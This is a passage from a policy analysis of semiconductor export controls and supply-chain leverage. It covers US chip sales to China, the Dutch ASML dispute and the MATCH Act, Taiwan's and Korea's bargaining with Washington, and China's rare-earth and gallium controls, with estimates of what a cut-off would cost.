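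In the 2030 columns, the United States has a lead of 5 both when it sells access and Chinese chipmaking disappoints, and when it denies access and Chinese chipmaking succeeds. Rhodium varies policy and production separately, but opponents of the controls argue that policy affects production, because companies that cannot get Nvidia chips will buy and improve Huawei's. If they are right, strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking more likely to succeed and the transactional policy makes it more likely to disappoint, so both policies tend towards the same lead in 2030. Denying access would then have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years. If Chinese production depends mostly on machines and memory that China cannot import anyway, denying access keeps its advantage throughout.

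Other published ratios differ widely because they measure different things. ServerNews reports an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute. IFP calculated in an earlier study that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. That figure covers only one year's new supply and is more an upper bound than a forecast.

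### Denying chips or selling them

Supporters of denying AI chips to China believe that the next few years matter most. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks think AI systems may soon do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that whoever has the most compute at that point could gain a decisive lead. Supporters also argue on safety grounds that American developers can slow down at a dangerous stage only if Chinese developers cannot use the pause to overtake them. If these arguments are right, a 12-fold lead in compute in 2027 is worth having even if it shrinks to 5-fold by 2030.

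Critics doubt that selling China weaker chips is a safe compromise, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP studied the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that the company had hoped to sell in China. It estimates that a training cluster built from the B30A would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from the B300, a difference that state subsidies could easily cover. CNAS adds that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American and allied companies.

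The strongest argument against denying China chips is the quality of Chinese models. ServerNews puts the best of them about six and a half months behind the best American ones, despite the 16-fold disadvantage in training compute. If such a large lead in chips keeps American models only months ahead, a larger one may not add much. IFP responds that Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which requires stronger American models to copy from. The six-and-a-half-month gap also doesn't yet show how Chinese developers would do without the chips they were forbidden to buy, because they could legally rent them until November 2026.

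Jensen Huang has argued for years that the US should sell chips to China because Chinese firms that build on American chips will keep needing them, while those cut off will fund a replacement for Nvidia. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have already encouraged a parallel Chinese industry, although it grants that they bought time. A threat to withhold chips is also more effective while the customer still depends on them, which was Fishman's point about deterrence. Nvidia would profit from selling to China, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but neither company's interest shows which policy is better.

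Selling chips to China creates dependence only if Beijing allows it, however, and Beijing has been reluctant. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed the H200 while domestic firms caught up, so it can use American chips to fill a temporary shortage and drop them later. American companies might then have financed and equipped the industry that replaces them. Chips that Nvidia has already sold also give Washington little leverage, because they will run for years whatever it decides, so it can only threaten to withhold future deliveries.

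A company that rents out compute can see who the customer is, knows roughly how much it uses and can end the service in a day. Renting through American hyperscalers would therefore leave Washington with more leverage per unit of compute than any other way of supplying China, and this is the route in Rhodium's transactional scenario. It would still give Chinese developers a great deal of computing power in the meantime. Because they would know that the service could end, they would also have a strong reason to move their most important work to Chinese chips as soon as they could.

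Washington's freedom to carry out such threats also depends on how China can retaliate. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry condemned the remote-access rule and warned of countermeasures. A week later it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told reporters that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, and that China still had "many options". The Straits Times found no evidence that the extension was linked to Trump's support for Huang's return to Nvidia.

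Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy that falls between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Such a policy repeatedly gives Chinese firms reason to doubt their supply of American compute, but leaves them enough of it to keep working while they replace it.

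## Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean suppliers: who controls an ally's monopoly

American controls on AI chips matter largely because China cannot yet replace the machines and memory that come from American allies. So far, Washington has had more say than the host governments over who may buy from ASML, TSMC and the Korean HBM makers, even though hosting such a company should give a government great power over everyone who needs its products. The host governments have used most of their bargaining strength to limit what Washington asks of them.

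### Why the three are hard to replace

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, point out that ASML relies on two German companies, Trumpf for light sources and Zeiss for optics. A competitor would have to match these suppliers as well as ASML, and then learn to combine the parts into a machine that can run day and night.

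Samsung and Intel buy the same machines as TSMC but have struggled to match its results. TSMC's advantage is largely its yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Its engineers raise the yield through thousands of small corrections during mass production, so the company with the most orders learns fastest. Customers design each chip around one manufacturer's process, so moving a finished design to another manufacturer can take more than a year.

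In HBM, thousands of vertical connections run through the stacked chips, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Each accelerator company tests a supplier's memory before using it, a process called qualification. Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, reportedly needed about eighteen months to qualify one version of its HBM with Nvidia.

None of these companies can work alone, which weakens each host government's hold on its monopoly because other governments can stop the same product. In a lecture described in *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026), the historian Chris Miller said that no country can make even a moderately advanced chip by itself. ASML's older machines, for example, use light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, so the American government can stop those parts from reaching the Netherlands, just as the Dutch government can stop the finished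 machines from leaving.

### How Washington obtained the Dutch controls

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+. Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light and which ASML could still sell them. The best of these, immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Chinese engineers can expose each wafer several times to print finer details than one exposure allows. The method costs more and spoils more chips, but Huawei's Ascend accelerators depend on it. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have over 300 running.

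In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the export controls that the United States had introduced the previous October. That September the Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines. The United States soon extended its own rules to some older models bound for advanced Chinese factories, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of those models. It regained formal control of the decision, but only by adopting the restriction the United States wanted.

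The foreign direct product rule lets Washington act without Dutch consent. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines built with American technology or containing chips made with it, as all modern lithography machines do. BIS exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that it trusted to run their own controls. Those governments can keep deciding for themselves as long as Washington is content with the results.

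### What the MATCH Act would demand

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give allied equipment-making countries 150 days to match American controls. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to control its machines directly, restrict the use of their essential components, or both. The rules would cover any machine with American content, however little.

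The bill covers every immersion DUV machine. It would also cut off all factories of five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, and of every Chinese maker of chip equipment. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban on equipment.

The bill's limits on servicing may matter more than its limits on sales. Unlike an Nvidia chip, a lithography machine needs spare parts, calibration and new software from its maker. The bill would require a licence for all such work at the listed factories, even remote advice, and would require officials to refuse the applications. ASML would then withhold support that its Chinese customers need every month, including for machines they have already paid for.

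The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time:

| Provision | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

Supporters of the bill have a commercial motive as well as a security one. American equipment makers already face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to close that gap and endorses the bill in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). The House text would bar officials from extending the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

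The bill would give the Netherlands little reason to refuse, because ASML would lose the same Chinese sales either way and complying would at least keep the licensing in Dutch hands. The one advantage of refusing is that the Dutch government could tell China it had no choice about an American ban, whereas China could punish it for adopting the ban itself. ASML could not use the same excuse, because China adopted decrees in 2026 that, according to IO+, threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules.

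### Dutch resistance

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill. Ministers were in Washington in June for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December members of parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten looked for European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

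The critics cited by IO+ think The Hague has let itself be pushed around for years despite holding Europe's strongest geopolitical leverage. But it is hard to see how the Netherlands could use that leverage against the United States, on which it depends for its defence. Refusing machines to Intel, Micron and TSMC's American factories would cost ASML far more than losing China would, and Washington could respond by withholding components. By Fishman's definition, ASML is a chokepoint against China but not against the United States, because cutting off the Americans would hurt the Dutch at least as much. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) advises middle powers to keep such leverage within allied coalitions as a deterrent and not to use it routinely, which assumes that the threat comes from outside the coalition.

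The bill's fate depends more on American politics. In July its backers arranged to put it in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported White House opposition in August, but support in Congress grew after the reports about Jensen Huang in November. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) put the chance of defeat at almost nil while the bill stayed attached to the defence budget, with a vote due in mid-December. Then Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might slip to the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for further restrictions on China.

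### What ASML and China would each lose

China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects it to provide about 20 per cent in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). The share has fallen because the rest of the business is growing rapidly. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives a forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion in total sales for the year, which would put Chinese sales at about €9 billion.

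That is a lot of money, but this is a relatively easy time to give it up. ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *光刻机卖爆！阿斯麦：中国市场很稳，英特尔是No.1*. It plans to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, but even that will not meet demand. Factories that buy EUV machines also need immersion machines, so other customers could probably buy many of the immersion machines that China no longer could. The loss would hurt ASML much more if the AI boom ended.

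ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would make China develop its own machines faster. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, replies that Beijing will develop them anyway and will eventually use the machines it buys to drive ASML out of the market. Moolenaar's claim that China will develop its own machines anyway fits Chinese policy, since self-sufficiency in chips was a government goal long before the bill. Dassen may still be right that the bill would speed this up, because Chinese factories cut off from ASML would have to buy from domestic toolmakers, just as Huang expects chip buyers to turn to domestic suppliers. Some critics also expect Chinese engineers to take apart and copy machines that they can no longer get serviced.

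China is closer to replacing imported DUV machines than EUV ones. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine in 2025. By then, a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030.

The Senate bill sets a high standard for deciding when China has caught up. A Chinese machine would count as comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it, and China would have to make enough to meet 75 per cent of demand from the countries under restriction. SMIC could manage with a much worse machine, so American leverage would begin to shrink well before China met the bill's standard.

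### Nexperia and the power of simple chips

The Dutch government itself came under pressure in a dispute over much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and that carmakers use by the hundred. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Zhang. The US government had already put Wingtech on its Entity List, and the day before the Dutch order it extended such listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company.

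China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban stopped most deliveries. Other companies sell similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, and cannot ship a car with the part missing. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico within weeks. China began to exempt civilian customers after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

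Beijing recovered only part of what it had lost. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang out of office. By then the company had split in practice. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which was looking for Chinese suppliers.

Nexperia's parts do not meet Fishman's definition of a chokepoint, because competitors could replace them within a year or so. But carmakers held only a few weeks' stock, and the Dutch government backed down before replacements could arrive. It had legal authority over Nexperia's head office, but China had authority over the plants where most of the chips were finished, which gave China more leverage for the first two months.

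### Taiwan's bargain with Washington

Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and possibly for its survival, so it can hardly threaten to cut off American buyers. Instead, in January 2026, it bargained over tariffs using TSMC's willingness to build abroad. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, including $100 billion that TSMC had already announced, and Taiwan's government promised at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help suppliers follow. In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent.

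The most valuable term exempted some Taiwanese chips from tariffs that Washington had threatened but largely not yet imposed. A Taiwanese company building a factory in America could import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity tariff-free during construction, and 1.5 times once it was finished. If TSMC were building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year, it could import chips equal to 250,000 wafers during construction, then 150,000 a year. The exemption gave TSMC a reason to keep building, since each new plant raised its allowance.

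The two governments signed a fuller agreement in February, in which Taiwan also agreed to abolish or reduce nearly all its tariffs on American goods. Eight days later the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 15 per cent rate Taiwan had negotiated. The chip terms kept their value, because chip tariffs rest on a separate national-security law.

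US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. Taiwanese officials also said that TSMC's overseas factories could use only processes at least two generations behind its newest ones. Taiwan has more control over where TSMC builds its best factories than over who they supply. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that two American senators appealed to the Trump administration, rather than to Taipei, to stop TSMC from making AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

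Taiwan has also tried to restrict chip exports on its own initiative. In September 2025 it announced that exporters would need approval to ship 47 products, including chips, to South Africa, which was pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the plan two days later, after South Africa offered talks, but South Africa did not withdraw its demand. South Africa is a small customer that buys many of its chips inside finished goods from other countries, so the case is weak evidence of what Taiwan could get from a country that depends more on its chips.

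### Does dependence on chips deter an attack?

Many people believe that TSMC also acts as a "silicon shield", protecting Taiwan from invasion because China and the United States would both lose too much if TSMC's factories stopped. Pham and Scholten think this argument gets the mechanism wrong. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, its factories would be worth seizing, as Indonesia's oil fields were for Japan in the Second World War. Conquest would then be China's outside option, in the sense used earlier.

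TSMC would be worth much less to an invader because it depends on foreign suppliers. The invader would need ASML's parts and servicing, American design software and Japanese chemicals, and the supplying countries could all refuse. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the lithography machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. They conclude that trade deters war when it involves goods that nobody can replace, and that the volume of trade matters less. The prospect of losing Western customers did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, because it could redirect its oil and gas to other buyers.

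The argument is convincing about seizure, since an occupier could probably not keep TSMC's best factories running for long. It is less convincing about preventing war, because China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and China could invade for other reasons even if it expected to capture no working factories. The lack of an invasion so far does not settle the matter, because American military power would also explain it.

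Export controls weaken the deterrent more immediately. China can be deterred only by the loss of things it still has, and it already cannot buy EUV machines or have TSMC make its most advanced AI chips. Destroying TSMC would now harm American AI companies, which rely on it for nearly all their accelerators, more than it would harm Chinese companies that are moving to chips made by SMIC. A Chinese leader concerned mainly with the AI race might even see that as a reason to attack. China would still lose the many other chips it gets from Taiwan and the servicing of its DUV machines, but the MATCH Act would cut off much of that servicing anyway, so the threat of losing it would deter China less.

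Pham and Scholten worry more about the long run. Each new restriction encourages China to replace foreign suppliers, and once it has done so, a war will hurt it less. They therefore want narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. The House version of the MATCH Act has an expiry date, but in both versions the condition for lifting the extended controls is that allies adopt their own. China would gain nothing under either version by changing its behaviour, so neither gives it a reason for restraint over Taiwan.

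Pham and Scholten acknowledge that their preference for preserving dependence assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects the greatest danger before 2030 might reasonably prefer to keep China's technology as far behind as possible until then. The January trade deal raises a similar problem on the American side, because the United States has less reason to fight for Taiwan's chips if it makes more of its own. Pham and Scholten accept TSMC's factories in Arizona as a sensible hedge and object only to rebuilding the whole supply chain in America. Lutnick's 40 per cent would fall between the two.

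### Korea in a memory shortage

South Korea entered 2026 in what looked like an ideal position. HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so the AI boom had created a shortage of both. Prices soared, and Samsung and SK Hynix made record profits. Akimitsu's concentration score for HBM implies market shares of about 57, 22 and 21 per cent:

57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174

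The two Korean companies therefore supply nearly four-fifths of the world's HBM. Micron, their American rival, could not come close to replacing them in a shortage.

Yet Seoul gained little visible benefit from this. In November 2025 it won its most useful concession on chips, a promise of tariff terms no worse than those of any comparable chip exporter, as part of a deal that included a large Korean investment pledge. In January 2026 Lutnick said that memory makers could either build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff. Ten days later Trump threatened to raise the general tariff on Korean goods from 15 to 25 per cent because the National Assembly had not yet passed the law needed for the investments. The Assembly passed it in March.

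The shortage probably made Lutnick's threat less believable, because American data-centre companies would have paid much of any tariff on memory they could not get elsewhere. That would have given Korea some protection, but not the power to make demands. To use the shortage as a threat, the Korean government would have had to stop its two biggest exporters from selling to their best customers in their most profitable year ever.

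Washington also has leverage over the companies themselves. Both make a large share of their memory in China and need American equipment to keep those factories up to date. They had open-ended permission to import it until the end of 2025. The United States then switched to annual licences, so it can now ask for something every year. Since December 2024, Korean companies have also needed an American licence to sell advanced HBM to China.

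The MATCH Act would be better for Korea than for the Netherlands. Its exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would cover the Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China. It would also cut CXMT off from foreign equipment and restrict the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. ASML would lose a customer that buys about a fifth of its output, while the Korean companies would have several more years before facing a serious Chinese competitor in HBM.

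## China's control of rare earths and gallium

China is the target of most of the controls described so far, but it also dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and data-centre builders need. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and produces 99 per cent of the world's gallium. In 2025 it used that position to make Washington suspend a new export control, one of the clearest cases so far of a government winning a concession by withholding such materials.

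### What the materials do

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Four of them make up 96 per cent of the market's value, according to the International Monetary Fund working paper *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026). These are the lighter neodymium and praseodymium and the scarcer, heavier dysprosium and terbium. All four are used mainly in permanent magnets. Adding dysprosium or terbium lets a magnet withstand higher temperatures, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold*. Lithography machines use strong magnets in the motors that position each wafer, and data centres use them in hard drives and cooling fans. Yttrium, another rare earth, protects the inside of chip-etching chambers from corrosive gases.

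The processor in an AI accelerator is made of silicon, so gallium matters mostly for the equipment around it. Gallium compounds go into lasers that send data between servers and into chips that convert electricity for those servers. Germanium goes into optical fibre.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Rare earths are so chemically similar that a refinery has to pass the dissolved ore through hundreds of steps to separate them, which uses a lot of energy and causes pollution. A new plant costs billions of dollars, takes years to get permits, and needs people who know the process. Yet the market is small. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that 2024 sales were about $6 billion for rare-earth oxides and about $25 billion for magnets.

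A newcomer therefore takes on a large fixed cost to enter a small market where Chinese incumbents can cut prices. The Mountain Pass mine in California produced most of the world's rare earths from the 1960s until 1995, but closed in 2002 after Chinese exports surged, according to China-US Focus. It later reopened and still sends some output to China for processing. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Chained to China* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party has deliberately pursued such chokepoints for years.

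Akimitsu tests whether geology explains the result by calculating the same concentration index for ore in the ground, mining and refining.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48 per cent |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93 per cent |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79 per cent |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90 per cent |

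The supply of all four minerals becomes more concentrated at every stage. China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines most of the metal. Brazil has a quarter of rare-earth reserves but mines almost none of them. Gallium has no ore of its own, but refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, can extract it as a by-product. Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

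Akimitsu concludes that governments and companies built this concentration rather than inherited it. This is convincing for gallium and graphite but less so for the heavy rare earths. The index counts all 17 metals together by weight, and the four magnet metals make up only 23 per cent of that weight. Bedford (2025) notes in *Rare Earths and Industry* that nearly all commercial deposits of heavy rare earths are in southern China and Myanmar. Bedford also credits decades of state strategy for China's dominance, but a government that wants its own supply of dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, has to find a deposit as well as build a refinery.

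### From a halt in 2010 to a worldwide rule

China first used rare earths as leverage in 2010, when it stopped exports to Japan after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships. Japan released the boat's captain days after reports of the halt appeared, though it was already under strong diplomatic pressure to do so. The Japanese government then paid for recycling, new mines and substitute materials, as Abraham (2025) recounts in *How the United States Lost the Rare Earth Materials War to China*. Manufacturers also learned to use less, and by Akimitsu's figures, products now contain nearly 30 per cent less rare earth per unit than in 2010.

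The present controls grew out of the dispute over chips. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its licensing rules for ASML's machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. The licensing system also addresses a weakness of commodity power. Producers normally cannot see what their customers are doing, but licence applicants have to tell Chinese officials who will use the metal and for what.

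On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking machines and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States. The ban covered "dual-use" forms, which have both civilian and military uses. China also began to scrutinise graphite exports to the United States more closely. Carnegie Endowment (2025) interpreted the choice of obscure metals as an attempt to hurt particular strategic industries without disrupting world commodity markets.

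China then began using its export controls for broader purposes. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it required export licences for seven rare earths, most of them heavy, and for magnets containing them. By May it controlled exports of 17 minerals, according to *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks* (Hendrix, 2025). The new licence requirement covered exports to every country, so European and Indian manufacturers ran short as well as American ones. Magnet exports fell sharply until June, and over the year the price of yttrium in Europe rose by as much as 4,400 per cent.

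On 9 October 2025 China announced a much broader set of rules, modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need Chinese approval to export certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 per cent or more of their value. Officials would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China also restricted the movement of skilled nationals and proprietary technology to foreign projects. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so Washington had to respond to rules that were not yet in force.

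In January 2026 China again restricted exports to Japan, banning dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark.

### What Washington gave up

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China matched each of the main American concessions with one of its own, but its control of minerals explains some of the American concessions better than others.

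| American concession | Closest Chinese counterpart | Likely role of the minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended the rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies | Suspended the October rare-earth rules | Large |
| Halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to fentanyl | Promised to restrict exports of the drug's ingredients | Uncertain |
| Kept a further 24-point tariff suspended | Suspended retaliatory tariffs | Some |
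| Suspended port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended port fees on American ships | Small |

The subsidiaries rule contributed to the Nexperia dispute. According to The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025), the rare-earth restrictions forced Washington to delay the rule. The timing supports this, since Washington issued the rule on 29 September, ten days before China's October announcement, and the two governments suspended their measures for the same period. But the timing also means that China mostly restored the situation of a month earlier. The truce left the chip controls of 2022 to 2024 in place.

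China had probably won more in the spring and summer of 2025. Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent in May, although falling financial markets and the prospect of empty shops also pushed it to do so. In July, after China agreed to speed up magnet licences, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip design software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 again was part of the same bargain. Nvidia had lobbied hard for those sales, so China's pressure over minerals may have contributed to a decision that some officials already favoured.

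Beijing had other means of pressure, especially its refusal to buy American soybeans in the autumn of 2025. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The tariff concessions lost much of their value because the Supreme Court ruling of February 2026 removed the legal basis for both tariffs in the table. The suspended export rule did not depend on the law used for those tariffs.

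Both governments have since renewed the arrangement for only weeks at a time. Bessent announced in September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule to that date (DIGITIMES (2026), *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule*). On 9 November China extended the suspension of its October rules to the same date (AsiaOne (2026), *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It also extended the suspension of its tariffs, port fees and measures against some American companies (Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

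On 24 November China also extended the suspension of the December 2024 ban, from 28 November to 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to American military users remains. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Beijing has paused the restrictions aimed specifically at the United States but kept the system behind them.

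Such short extensions suit a government that wants to keep its threat credible. The Straits Times notes that China could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, with no new announcement. China extended it instead, even though it said that the American chip rule of November 2026 violated the two leaders' understanding. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. China's control of the minerals has therefore held back one broad American export rule, but it has not prevented every new restriction.

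### How much a cut-off would cost

Fishman compares $3.4 billion in Chinese export earnings with an American loss of more than $600 billion, or 2.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), from a neodymium shortage. The comparison makes China's control of rare earths look like an almost perfect weapon. Fishman attributes the loss figure to researchers at the US Geological Survey (USGS) but does not name their study.

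The agency's own *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) puts the loss at $383 million if China stopped supplying neodymium to the United States for a year, less than 1/1,500 of the sum Fishman cites. The often-quoted $154 million is the same estimate multiplied by a 40 per cent chance of the cut-off happening. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated the cost of losing gallium and germanium together in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*.

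| Estimate | What the United States loses | Cost to its GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Fishman | 30 per cent of neodymium supply | over $600 billion |
| *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* | Chinese neodymium | $383 million |
| Same | Chinese samarium | $4.5 billion |
| Same | Chinese gallium | $1.4 billion |
| Same | Chinese germanium | $0.8 billion |
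| Nassar and colleagues | Chinese gallium and germanium together | $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion) |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 80 per cent of all rare earths and magnets | 1.5 per cent, or roughly $450 billion |

The most likely source of the $600 billion is an earlier type of USGS model, such as the one in Manley, Alonso and Nassar's *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies* (2022), though this is inferred from the model's method and has not been confirmed. The model connects minerals to the industries that use them and calculates how far output would fall at different levels of disruption. If a model of this kind does not let companies economise, a carmaker that loses 30 per cent of its magnets has to make about 30 per cent fewer cars, and its suppliers lose business too.

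The 2025 model lets buyers and producers adjust. It assumes that China cuts off only the United States, so that American companies can compete for metal made elsewhere and other countries share the shortage. The initial shortage is therefore

US imports from China ÷ (US imports from China + production outside China)

If the United States imported 10 tonnes from China and other countries produced 40, losing the Chinese supply would create a shortage of 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. Higher prices then discourage the less valuable uses, and idle plants start up over six months. The loss from samarium is almost twelve times the loss from neodymium because other countries produce a fair amount of neodymium but hardly any samarium. Makers of missiles, spacecraft and navigation instruments would bear most of the samarium loss. The semiconductor industry would bear about 95 per cent of the loss from gallium.

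Part of the remaining gap arises because Bogmans and colleagues model a cutoff of all rare earths at once. A buyer who is short of one metal can sometimes use another, but not if both are missing. The USGS warns against adding its estimates for this reason. Even added together, its rare earth estimates come to only about $12 billion, so the number of metals cannot be the whole explanation. The IMF model also assumes that companies can hardly replace rare earths in the first year, and it includes the damage passed from each factory to its customers. American car production falls by 9 per cent in the model. Over more than five years, when companies can redesign products and find other suppliers, the loss almost disappears. Japan and Germany would lose 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of GDP in the short run.

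The $600 billion loss that Fishman cites is hard to believe, even when compared with this severe scenario. It would mean that losing less than a third of the supply of one metal costs more than losing four-fifths of every rare earth. It would also be nearly three times the value of all American production that depends directly on rare earths, which Bogmans and colleagues put at 0.8 per cent of GDP.

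The asymmetry still holds, but it is weaker. China's $3.4 billion comes from sales to the whole world, so banning exports to the United States alone would cost it less than that in lost sales. The American loss could be anywhere from a few times to more than a hundred times larger, depending mainly on how well companies cope in the first months. These figures leave out what China would lose in the long run if customers found other suppliers, as Japan did. They also leave out the harm to American AI companies if China cut off ASML or chip factories in Taiwan, because the models cover shortages only in the importing country.

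### How long replacement would take

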